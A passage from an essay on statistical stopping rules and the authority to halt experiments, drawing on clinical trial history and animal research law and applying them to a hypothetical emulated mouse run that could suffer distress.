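These methods start from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose the planners of the heart attack trial expect that the drug, if it works, will prevent 40% of heart attacks. Then there would be 60 heart attacks in the drug group for every 100 in the placebo group, so the next heart attack would have a 62.5% chance of being in the placebo group. If the drug does nothing, the chance is 50%. So each heart attack in the placebo group multiplies the ratio by 0.625/0.5, or 1.25, and each one in the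 drug group multiplies it by 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. The ratio starts at 1. In the invented trial it reaches 9.8 at the first look, 21 at the second, 44 at the third and 157 at the fourth.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains this kind of calculation as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each heart attack, bets a quarter of the money that it will occur in the placebo group. If the drug does nothing, the gambler is equally likely to gain or lose 25%, so the average holding stays at $1. If the drug works, the money tends to grow.

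A gambler in a fair game is unlikely to get rich. Suppose everyone who reaches $40 stops there. The average must still be $1 and nobody can hold less than zero, so at most one gambler in 40 can get that far. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If *M*ₜ is the gambler's money after observation *t*, and the treatment does nothing, then

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α.

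The committee therefore stops the trial when the ratio reaches 1/α. The boundaries in the table allow a 2.5% chance of falsely finding benefit and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding harm, so the matching α for benefit is 0.025 and the limit is 40. In the invented trial, the ratio crosses this limit by the third look, but the committee could have checked after every heart attack and stopped somewhat sooner.

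Each multiplier in the chain is an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that, if the treatment does nothing, averages at most 1 given everything that came before. Likelihood ratios are the classic example. Abraham Wald built a test on them in the 1940s to check the quality of wartime production. The test never caught on in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because it can continue without reaching a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses.

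Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that tests based on e-values are formally equivalent to adaptive designs, which let researchers change a trial partway through according to its results. In an adaptive design, the statistician tracks the false-positive risk allowed for the rest of the trial, given the results so far. The product of the e-values and α gives the same quantity. At the first look in the invented trial, it is 9.8 × 0.025, or about 0.25, so the rest of the trial could run a test with a 25% false-positive rate without breaking the overall guarantee. The test ends when this figure reaches 1.

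The two traditions differ mainly in what they try to achieve. Designers of adaptive trials want to use up the whole permitted error, because that gives the best chance of detecting a real effect. People who use e-values accept a lower chance of detecting one so that they can continue later, even past the planned end.

Sokolova and Sokolov measured this loss in 50,000 simulated trials with up to 200 patients per group, in which a treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. With 20 looks, an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary detected the effect 86% of the time and the e-value rule 72%. With five looks, the figures were 87% and 69%. The gap almost closed when the effect was large and widened when it was small.

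Their most striking claim is that the ranking reverses when researchers check after every pair of patients, with 75% for the e-value and only 10% for the group-sequential boundary. A reader might distrust the 10% figure, because the boundary produced false positives 4.3% of the time when its target was 2.5%, so the recalibration had failed. Standard theory also gives no reason to expect a collapse, since the O'Brien-Fleming constant rises only from 2.04 to about 2.24 even with continuous looking. The problem probably comes from applying a bell-curve formula to the first handful of patients.

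The better argument for e-values in an emulation experiment is practical. At ten times natural speed, the mouse run produces a distress reading every six minutes, day and night. Software can multiply in each reading as it arrives, and the monitor on call can act on the result at once. The guarantee holds for ten readings or 700, and it still holds if the laboratory extends the run. The mouse run has no control group, so it also resembles the trials in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026), in which every patient gets the treatment and the outcome is yes or no. That paper designs e-values for small samples and concludes that they are a viable alternative to the best existing methods.

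The size of the bet is one of two choices that need care. If the planners of the heart attack trial had expected the drug to prevent only 10% of heart attacks, the ratio at the fourth look would have been 6.6 instead of 157, and the trial would have continued. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, a bet that was too small cut the chance of detecting the effect from 72% to 12%.

The other is the description of a run in which nothing is wrong. Distress probably comes in bouts, so a distressed hour makes the next one more likely to be distressed. Brannath and Fischer's condition allows for this, because each e-value only has to average at most 1 given the past. But the planners must say how likely distress is after a distressed hour as well as after a calm one. If they specify only an average for the whole run, a single long bout could push the ratio over the limit and stop the run for harm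 when there was none.

### How early stopping exaggerates benefits

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate the benefit, even when the statistics are sound, because trials are more likely to cross the stopping limit during a lucky run. In the heart attack trial, stopping at the first look under Pocock's rule requires a split of at least 28 to 12. The estimated reduction in heart attacks will then be at least 57%, even if the true figure is 30%.

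Bassler and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this in practice. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early. For each question they divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. The ratio averaged 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20% (a relative risk of 0.80), the stopped trials would typically have found a cut of about 43% (a relative risk of 0.57). The discrepancy was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule made no difference to it. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

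Several statisticians replied that the comparison was biased. If ten trials test the same drug under the same stopping rule and the three luckiest stop early, the other seven are, by selection, less lucky. The three overstate the benefit and the seven understate it, so comparing them makes the exaggeration look larger than it is. Pooling all ten gives an estimate close to the truth, while excluding the stopped trials would make the drug look worse than it is. I think the critics are right about the size of the exaggeration, but their argument doesn't help a doctor whose only evidence is one trial that stopped early.

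Regulators accept that the bias exists and ask for corrections. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the international body that wrote E6(R3), recommends methods that adjust the estimated effect for the chance of early stopping. It also asks sponsors to report two analyses, one of the data that triggered the stop and one that adds the data that came in afterwards. In the Brazilian stroke trial, adding 47 patients changed the odds ratio only from 2.24 to 2.28, which is mildly reassuring, though most of the patients were the same in both analyses.

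The same bias affects findings of harm. If a laboratory stops a mouse emulation run because distress has crossed a limit, the share of distressed hours up to that point will probably overstate how much distress the protocol causes. Stopping may still have been right, but the next laboratory should not treat that share as the expected rate.

### Why boundaries are guidelines

Crossing a boundary doesn't normally end a trial by itself. DeMets and Lan warn against treating boundaries as absolute rules, and the FDA's draft describes a committee as "guided by" its statistical plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main standard for reporting trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines".

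The main reason is that Z summarises one outcome, while the decision depends on several. When the beta-blocker trial crossed its limit, the board still debated at length whether to stop. The data showed that propranolol worked for about three years, but if the trial stopped, it could not show whether patients should take the drug for five. The board decided that the public needed the result. A different board could reasonably have continued, especially if a worrying side effect had begun to appear.

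Continuing an experiment after the results cross the boundary for benefit doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, because the committee has only passed up a chance to declare success. But if the committee stops before the results reach the boundary and declares success anyway, the guaranteed limit on that risk no longer holds.

Futility limits, which call for stopping a trial that has little chance of showing a benefit, can be binding or non-binding. ICH recommends non-binding limits, which a committee may override without raising the false-positive rate. Some designs make the futility limit binding so that they can relax the limit for benefit. If the committee then ignores the futility limit, the false-positive rate can rise above its planned level. The SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke used non-binding limits. Ciolino and colleagues report that it stopped for futility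 at its fourth interim analysis, after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

A committee for the mouse run would need some of the same discretion. A fault in the logging software could push the readings over a limit while the mouse was calm, and the computational neuroscientist might recognise the fault within an hour. But if the run continues during that hour and the readings turn out to be accurate, the mouse will have gone through ten more simulated hours of distress.

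## Stopping for harm: how much evidence is enough

Pausing the mouse run as soon as the readings cross the limit would spare the mouse those ten hours. But if the software turned out to be at fault, the pause would be a false stop, which means stopping for harm when there was none. The opposite mistake is to continue while the subject suffers. With a given set of data, any limit that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Clinical trials usually lean towards accepting more false stops.

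### Why harm usually needs less proof

The FDA's draft guidance says that committees should usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol for a trial of low-dose aspirin, gives the simplest reason, which is that patients' safety comes first.

A second reason is that the two findings have different uses. A finding of benefit may lead doctors to give a drug to millions of people, so it has to be solid. Knowing that a new drug is unlikely to help is often enough reason to abandon it. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006), a collection of case studies, includes an example from the Coronary Drug Project. By February 1973, 19.9% of the men taking a low dose of oestrogen had died, against 18.8% on placebo. The difference could easily have been chance,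 but the men on oestrogen also had more blood clots and somewhat more deaths from cancer. The committee considered how likely the trend was to become a clear benefit by the end of the trial, and the project dropped the treatment the next month without trying to prove that oestrogen was killing people.

Some trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. HOPE and CURE, two large trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks and strokes, required a Z of 4 to stop for benefit in the first half of the trial and 3 in the second. To stop for harm, they required a Z of 3 in the first half and 2 in the second. For both benefit and harm, the results had to cross the limit at two reviews in a row.

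The FEAST trial had no such limit for harm when it needed one. It tested rapid infusions of fluid in severely ill African children with signs of shock. These infusions are routine in rich countries, but the hospitals in the trial mostly did not give them. Todd, Heyderman and colleagues (2013), in *When enough is enough*, explain that their monitoring committee agreed to stop for benefit at a p-value below 0.2%. The members later decided that stopping for harm should need less evidence, but never settled on a number. In January 2011, 10.2% of the children given rapid fluids had died within 48 hours, compared with 7.0% of the others, with a p-value of 0.4%. The committee stopped the trial, arguing mainly that the infusions could no longer turn out better than the care these children would normally get.

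### When committees wait for stronger evidence

Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, but many do not. DeMets and colleagues describe nine trials in which a treatment did harm, and most of those trials used the same stopping limit for harm and benefit.

One reason to wait is that the treatment may also be doing good. The FDA's draft describes a drug that seems to be working on the main endpoint while a worrying trend appears in a side effect. The committee then needs a precise estimate of the harm to weigh against the benefit. The PROMISE trial tested milrinone, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, in people with severe heart failure. At the first review, 13 patients on milrinone had died and 6 on placebo. The board continued the trial for more than a year because many doctors believed that milrinone made patients feel better. A drug that relieved symptoms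 without affecting survival might still be worth taking, so the board had to find out whether milrinone was harmful or neutral. It recommended stopping in October 1990, after 143 deaths on milrinone and 114 on placebo, although the overall Z was still inside the limit. Most of the excess deaths were among the sickest patients.

Early signs of harm can also disappear. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women who already had heart disease, more women in the hormone group than in the control group died of heart disease early on (p = 0.02). The board let the trial continue, and by the end the two groups had almost identical rates of heart attacks and deaths from heart disease.

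The third reason is that weak evidence may not change what doctors do. If a treatment is already widely used and a committee stops its trial on weak evidence, doctors may keep prescribing it to people outside the trial. This concern was a major factor in the next example.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These people are about four times as likely to die as survivors without the extra beats. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress the beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief with three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

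DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how each patient first tried one or more of the drugs openly. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they received either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. The planners wanted 4,400 patients, enough to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They planned a one-sided test for benefit only, partly because they had no interest in proving that the drugs did harm.

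The monitoring board met in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. It asked to tighten the test for benefit from 5% to 2.5% and to add a limit for harm at the same level. The members called the harm limit "advisory" because they didn't want to be bound by it. According to DeMets and Friedman, they did not expect to need it.

In September 1988, the board saw its first results, from 1,147 patients in two groups labeled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. The simple formula used earlier for heart attacks gives a Z of about 3.4 in magnitude for this difference. But the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the planners expected by the end, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation, did not ask which group was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

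The 19 deaths were among the patients taking the drugs, and the figures had crossed the advisory limit for harm. But some deaths were missing from the database. After clinics reported them, the September count became 22 on the drugs and 10 on placebo, a Z of about 2.1, which no longer crossed the limit. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its conclusion would have been right, but its evidence would have weakened within weeks.

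The data centre warned the sponsor in January 1989 that the gap was growing. The board held a conference call on 2 March, learned which group was which, and asked the clinics to search for unreported deaths. It met again in mid-April. By then, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on the matching placebos, giving a Z-score of about 3.7. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 and 22. The board recommended dropping both drugs, although only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred. It told the sponsor that day. The investigators heard the next day, and the public soon afterwards.

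Between the September and April meetings, at least 11 more people taking the trial drugs died suddenly. One benefit of the delay was a more credible result. Doctors were treating many people outside the trial with the same drugs, and DeMets and Friedman argue that those people might have kept taking them if the result had been unconvincing.

Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial that added a placebo group for the first two weeks of treatment. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks, compared with 3 on placebo. The chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the board stopped that trial too. Because of its experience with the first two drugs, the board required less evidence of harm for the third.

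### The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial

The Women's Health Initiative compared a combination of oestrogen and progestin with a placebo in 16,608 postmenopausal women. The investigators hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease and worried mainly that they would cause breast cancer. Because most of the women were healthy, the planners required less evidence to stop the trial for harm (the 10% level) than for benefit (the 5% level).

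*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how, to develop the plan, the statisticians invented sets of results with various mixtures of good and bad effects and asked the board's members whether they would stop the trial in each case. The members' answers depended mainly on heart disease and breast cancer. The plan therefore gave breast cancer its own limit at the full 10% level. The other harms shared a 10% allowance, which made each of their limits stricter.

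The hormones could also help with some diseases and make others worse, so the plan included a *global index*, which counted the women who had at least one of eight serious outcomes: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lungs, breast cancer, colorectal cancer, cancer of the womb lining, hip fracture, or death from another cause. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its own limit and the Z for the global index was below −1. Fixing the index in advance prevents anyone from picking the outcomes that suit a conclusion. However, the index gave a broken hip and a stroke equal weight. The planners had considered weighting the diseases by severity but could not agree on the weights.

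The table gives the main results as of the end of February 2002, when 8,506 women were taking hormones and 8,102 the placebo. A negative Z means the hormone group did worse.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Z | Limit for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
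| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 1.89 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

Breast cancer had crossed its limit and the global index supported stopping. The regular board meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians used the time to repeat the analysis with data up to the end of April. The Z-score for breast cancer moved closer to zero, to −2.92, but was still beyond the limit. On 31 May the board recommended stopping about three years early, and the director of the sponsoring institute, who was at the meeting, accepted.

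The result depended on decisions made years before. The breast cancer Z of −3.19 would not have crossed the limit used for the other diseases. The plan also gave early cases less weight, on the theory that hormones take about three years to affect the heart and ten to affect cancer. Without the weights, the Z would have been −2.05, which would not have crossed the breast cancer limit.

The same theory delayed recognition that the hormones were increasing heart disease. Heart attacks, strokes and clots rose soon after women started the hormones, in the period that the weighting discounted. The board also asked for unweighted figures, and in 2000 and 2001 it had participants told about the early risks, but no disease had crossed its stopping limit. If a protocol for running a mouse emulation discounted the first few days as a settling-in period, it could hide distress in the same way.

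The board also considered grounds for stopping other than the limits. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone ended in 2004 because of strokes, although no disease had crossed its limit. The board could not agree on a recommendation, so the institute consulted a second committee and then stopped the trial.

The board had to decide only whether the women in its trial should keep taking these pills, and its evidence was adequate for that. Stopping the trial did not settle what the findings meant for other women. In February 2026, the FDA approved new labels for six hormone products, removing heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It cited randomised studies in which women who started hormones within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and deaths. The risks of heart disease and breast cancer remain in a less prominent section of the label,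 according to the FDA's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026).

### A stopping rule for the mouse run

Nobody has measured how often a marker of distress would appear in an emulated mouse, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the marker appears in 2% of hours when the mouse is untroubled and in 10% when it is distressed, and that each hour is independent of the others. The likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, then changes as follows:

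- A marked hour multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, which is 5.
- A clear hour multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, which is about 0.92.

As explained in the section on stopping boundaries, stopping when the ratio reaches 10 keeps the false-stop rate to at most 10%, and stopping at 100 keeps it to at most 1%.

Two marked hours bring the ratio to 25. Ten clear hours then lower it to 10.7, and an eleventh lowers it to 9.8, so two marked hours stop the run under the 10% rule only if both come within the first 12 hours. Three marked hours bring the ratio to 125, which stays high enough through 29 clear hours, so they stop the run if all three come within the first 32. The 1% rule requires at least three marked hours, and three are enough only if they come within the first five hours. The table gives the latest hour by which each number of marked hours must have occurred to stop the run.

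| Marked hours so far | 10% rule (ratio 10) | 1% rule (ratio 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | hour 12 | not enough |
| 3 | hour 32 | hour 5 |
| 4 | hour 52 | hour 25 |
| 5 | hour 72 | hour 45 |
| 6 | hour 92 | hour 65 |

Each additional marked hour extends the deadline by about 20 hours. The ratio tends to rise if the marker appears more often than about once every 20 hours, and to fall otherwise.

To estimate how long a distressed mouse would wait, it's easier to add logarithms than to multiply. In an average distressed hour, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by

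0.10 × ln 5 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.161 − 0.077 = 0.084.

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and dividing it by 0.084 gives about 27 hours. The logarithm of 100 is twice as large, so the 1% rule takes about 55 hours. The mouse is distressed during all of these hours, although only about one in ten shows the marker.

Both estimates are slightly too low. The ratio can cross the limit only in a marked hour, when it jumps fivefold, so it usually lands well above the limit. Allowing for this overshoot, the average waits are about 35 and 62 hours, and the real false-stop rates are about 6% and 0.6%. Each tenfold cut in the false-stop rate still adds about 27 hours to the average wait for a distressed mouse.

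Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how often such runs cause distress. If 50 of 100 runs are distressing, choosing the 1% rule instead of the 10% rule adds about 1,365 hours of distress in total and prevents at most 4.5 false stops among the other 50 runs. That is at least 300 more hours of distress for each false stop prevented. If only one of the 100 runs is distressing, the same choice adds 27 hours of distress and prevents up to about nine false stops, which could be as little as three hours for each one.

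A laboratory that insists on the 1% rule for an untried protocol is therefore making a strong claim that either distress is very unlikely or a few days of computing matter more than weeks of a mouse's suffering. For a first run, the 10% rule seems better, and a laboratory could reasonably go higher. A false stop may also harm the emulation, depending on what happens to it afterwards.

What the committee should believe when the run stops also depends on the prior chance of distress. A ratio of 10 raises a prior chance of 50% to about 91%, but raises a prior chance of 1% to only about 9%. Bayesian methods make the prior explicit and let planners set the stopping limit as a probability. *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop* suggests that, for a trial of cooling in newborn babies, the required probability should arguably be lower for harm than for benefit.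 A committee might sensibly pause a mouse run even when distress is less likely than not.

The reasons for demanding more proof mostly don't apply to the mouse run. The maze gives the mouse no benefit that could outweigh its distress, whereas patients might have gotten such relief from milrinone. Incomplete data, which nearly embarrassed the CAST board, should be rare when software logs each reading as it happens. More proof could be needed to persuade other laboratories if they were running the same emulation and doubted that it could suffer. Even then, the laboratories could combine their existing logs before anyone prolonged a distressing run to convince them.

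### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule above is quick only if the distress begins at the start. Suppose the mouse is untroubled for ten days and the marker appears in five of those 240 hours, about the expected number. The ratio falls to roughly 0.000006. If the mouse then becomes distressed, the ratio takes about 169 hours to climb to 10. The mouse suffers for about a week before the experiment stops because the ratio still includes the evidence from the first ten days.

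One remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 after each five-day pause. With six blocks of five days, each block can use a sixth of the 10% allowance, which raises the limit from 10 to 60. A mouse that becomes distressed at the start of a block then waits about 49 hours for the experiment to stop, ignoring overshoot. This is longer than 27 hours but much shorter than a week.

The least realistic assumption is that the hours are independent. Suppose that an untroubled mouse shows the marker in 2% of hours overall, but that half of the hours that follow a marked hour are also marked, perhaps because the mouse gets stuck in a corner of the maze and takes a while to settle. Under the 10% rule, the chance of a false stop in the first 32 hours then rises from about 4% to about 11%, which is already above the rule's intended maximum for the whole run.

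Counting bouts instead of hours would fix most of this, but a nine-hour bout would then count the same as a single bad hour. It's better to keep the hourly readings and use living mice to estimate how long bouts last in each condition. Later hours in a bout would then count for less at first, and for more once the bout had lasted longer than is usual for an untroubled mouse.

The marker may also be weaker than the planners think. If it appears in 5% of a distressed mouse's hours instead of 10%, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, and when the run stops depends mostly on chance. Between a fifth and a quarter of such runs would reach day 30 without a stop, and the planners could not tell from the log that the rule had failed. They could reduce this risk by assuming a smaller difference from the start, but the rule would then take longer to stop a run when distress is obvious.

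CAST illustrates a worse possibility, in which a marker is closely associated with the harm but changing the marker doesn't change the harm. Extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, yet more patients died. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trials that measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about, uses the same example. It prompts planners to consider whether such a trial can adequately capture the treatment's harms. An emulation laboratory could easily repeat the mistake by damping the neurons that produce the marker. The readings would improve, but the mouse might be just as distressed as before. The 10% guarantee covers only how often the marker triggers a stop in an untroubled mouse, so it doesn't limit how often a suffering mouse goes unnoticed.

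Finally, the rule treats all marked hours alike. One hour of the worst pain a mouse can feel multiplies the ratio by 5, as a mild hour does, and the run continues. In medicine, by contrast, investigators can sometimes attribute certain events to a drug from a single case, without comparing rates between groups. The FDA's draft mentions agranulocytosis, a collapse in infection-fighting white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels.

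The mouse run could have a similar exception. Suppose some pattern of activity appears once in 100,000 hours in untroubled mice and once in 1,000 hours in distressed ones. A single appearance would multiply the ratio by 100. A separate rule could stop the run as soon as the pattern appeared, and would add less than one percentage point to the false-stop rate over 720 hours. In practice, nobody will have watched untroubled mice for long enough to know such a rate, so the committee would have to list extreme signs in advance, using what vets and pain scientists know about injured animals, and agree that any one of them pauses the run until somebody has checked the recording.

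## Who has the authority to stop a run

Agreeing that an extreme sign should pause the mouse run doesn't settle who may pause it, or who decides what happens next. An experiment's rules have to assign four separate powers:

- to recommend a stop, which binds nobody
- to order a stop, which the people running the experiment must obey
- to pause at once, without waiting for anyone to agree
- to allow the experiment to resume

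A pause offers no protection if the person who wanted to continue the run can lift it a minute later. A stop order that takes a week to obtain is also useless for a run that lasts three days.

### Drug trials

In a drug trial, the monitoring committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them, even for a temporary halt. But the FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation to the agency, even when the side effects that prompted it are not classed as serious. Sponsors or investigators must also tell the ethics review board about significant new information, and the FDA's draft gives a committee's recommendations as an example.

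The sponsor's power to decide is also limited. Under US drug regulations, a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected trials within five working days. The FDA can also order a stop through a *clinical hold*. During a hold on an ongoing trial, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. An ethics review board can stop work at the sites it oversees by suspending its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

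Pausing requires the least paperwork. A doctor who is worried about a patient can withhold the next dose, and a sponsor that learns of an immediate hazard can change the trial before notifying the authorities.

The power to restart a trial can matter as much as the power to stop it. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid vaccine trials worldwide after a British participant developed symptoms of an inflamed spinal cord. The British regulator let the British trial resume within a week, but the FDA didn't let the American trial resume until late October.

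### Rennes

In January 2016 the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. Six men in one group took 50 milligrams a day and two took a placebo. On the evening of Sunday 10 January, after five doses, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning and stopped the trial later that day. The man who fell ill on Sunday died on 17 January, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

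The French government's social affairs inspectorate found that Biotrial had not asked the hospital about the man's condition before it gave the others their next dose. The inspectorate also criticised the company for not telling the other volunteers about him, since they might have refused the dose, and for taking until 14 January to alert the drug regulator. Biotrial maintained that it had followed the rules. Nobody can say whether skipping the sixth dose would have spared the other men, who had already taken five.

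The doctors in Rennes had the authority to withhold a dose, but the trial continued because that was the default, and stopping required somebody to make a decision early on a Monday morning. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on first tests in humans to make stopping the default after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

About twelve hours passed between the hospital admission and the next dose. An emulated mouse running at ten times natural speed would live through five days in that time.

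### The AstraZeneca board

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic Covid in its American trial, counting cases up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board had already seen later data. It wrote to the company and to US health officials that the vaccine was between 69% and 74% effective in those data, and it accused the company of choosing the most favourable results. Within a day of the announcement, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal agency involved in the trial, made the board's concern public. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis on 25 March, in which the vaccine was 76% effective.

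The dispute was about a small correction to a public announcement, not about whether to stop, but it shows how an advisory board can prevail. The board had no power to correct the announcement itself, and it succeeded because its letter also went to a public agency that was willing to contradict the company. A committee for the mouse run that reported only to the laboratory would lack that outside support, so its charter should name someone outside the laboratory who receives every recommendation at the same time as the sponsor.

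### When sponsors stop for other reasons

Sponsors can also end a trial that no committee wants to stop. The CONVINCE trial compared a long-acting form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older drugs in 16,602 people. The sponsor closed it two years early for commercial reasons, before anyone had unblinded the results. Black and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2003 that 364 people on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The total was well under half the number the plan called for, so the trial could not establish whether the treatments were equally good. In an accompanying editorial, *Stopping Medical Research to Save Money*, Psaty and Rennie called the decision a broken pact with the researchers and patients.

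Such decisions seem to have become more common. The Priority Review's *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026), a weekly digest of drug news, reports a finding that about 60% of industry trials stopped for a stated reason are now attributed to business reasons or a choice by the sponsor, twice the earlier share. The label is vague, and some sponsors may have used it to avoid describing disappointing results.

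Public funders can also end a trial's funding. Patel, Liu and Jena found that 383 of 11,008 clinical trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health lost their grants between the end of February and mid-August 2025, affecting more than 74,000 participants. The government cancelled the grants because its priorities had changed, not because monitoring committees had found harm or benefit.

A monitoring committee can't make a sponsor keep paying, and giving it that power would be unreasonable. When a drug trial closes, the participants still have homes and doctors, but if the money for the mouse run disappears on day 12, the mouse exists only as a checkpoint. This is a saved state from which the laboratory could restart it, and whoever takes over the computers may erase it. A sponsor should therefore agree on who will look after the checkpoint and pay in advance for storage, which costs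 little compared with building the emulation.

### Stopping animal research

In the United States, each institution that experiments on animals covered by federal rules must have an *institutional animal care and use committee*. The head of the institution appoints at least three members, including a vet and someone with no other tie to the institution. eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, in the online federal regulations, gives this committee powers that a monitoring committee lacks. It can suspend work it previously approved if a majority votes to do so at a meeting with a quorum. A senior official must then review the reasons, take corrective action, and report to the Department of Agriculture's inspection service and any federal agency that funds the work. Officials may reject research the committee has approved, but they can't overrule its rejections.

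Under the suspension clause, the committee can suspend an experiment only if it finds that the researchers are departing from the description it approved. If an animal suffers more than anyone expected while the researchers follow that description exactly, the clause doesn't clearly apply. Southern Illinois University's *IACUC Policy 330* quotes a broader version from the US Public Health Service, which also covers breaches of the Animal Welfare Act and of the standard guide to laboratory animal care. Even under that version, the committee has to show that somebody broke a rule, whereas a drug trial's committee can recommend stopping when everyone has followed the rules.

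A committee that needs a quorum can't act quickly, so some institutions let someone else pause work. Under the University of Maryland's *Suspension of Animal Use Activities* (2024), the university's vet can immediately suspend activities that are inconsistent with adequate care. A senior official can also halt any animal work on their own authority. The rules for resuming work are stricter. CITI Program's *Essentials for IACUC Members*, a training course for committee members, teaches that only the committee can reverse a suspension it has imposed.

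British law relies more on licences and on duties for named people. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires a government minister to classify the likely severity of each procedure as non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe. The minister must also judge whether the expected benefit justifies the harm. One named person is then responsible for carrying out the project and complying with the licence.

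Each licence also contains severity limits, which are more specific than the four categories. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Project Licence Standard Condition 18 notification* (2026) gives examples: researchers must kill a mouse that loses 20% of its body weight compared with untreated mice of the same age, or one whose tumour exceeds 1.44 square centimetres (length times breadth). If an experiment breaches a limit, or seems likely to, the licence holder must notify the department within 72 hours. Notifying is not an admission of wrongdoing and may lead to no action or to a change in the licence. Failing to notify breaches the licence and is likely to trigger an investigation.

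The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* also requires a licence for the premises, which must name a person who oversees the animals' welfare and a vet or other qualified adviser. If either is worried about an animal, they must tell the researcher in charge. If they can't reach that researcher, they must have the animal cared for or, if necessary, humanely killed. A government inspector can require that an animal suffering excessively be killed immediately, and in urgent cases the minister can suspend a licence without the usual delay.

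The table compares the main arrangements.

| Power | US drug trials | US animal research | UK animal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a stop | Monitoring committee | Vet, staff or anyone who raises a concern | Named welfare officer and vet |
| Order a stop | Sponsor; FDA; ethics board for its own sites | Animal care committee; senior official | Minister, by suspending or revoking a licence |
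| Pause at once | Investigator or sponsor | Vet, where the institution's policy allows it | Licence holder |
| Allow resumption | Sponsor, unless the FDA or ethics board ordered the stop | Animal care committee, after its own suspension | Minister, after suspending a licence |

British severity limits would suit the mouse run well, because researchers can act on them without waiting for a meeting. The reporting deadlines would be too long. At ten times natural speed, the whole run would be over in 72 hours, the time allowed for a report. The Home Office's *PPL Standard Condition 18 Notification Form* (2026), which covers the same duty for the laboratories it regulates, provides for a review within 40 working days. Those eight weeks would be about 560 days for the emulated mouse, much of a living mouse's lifespan.

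### Whether these laws cover software

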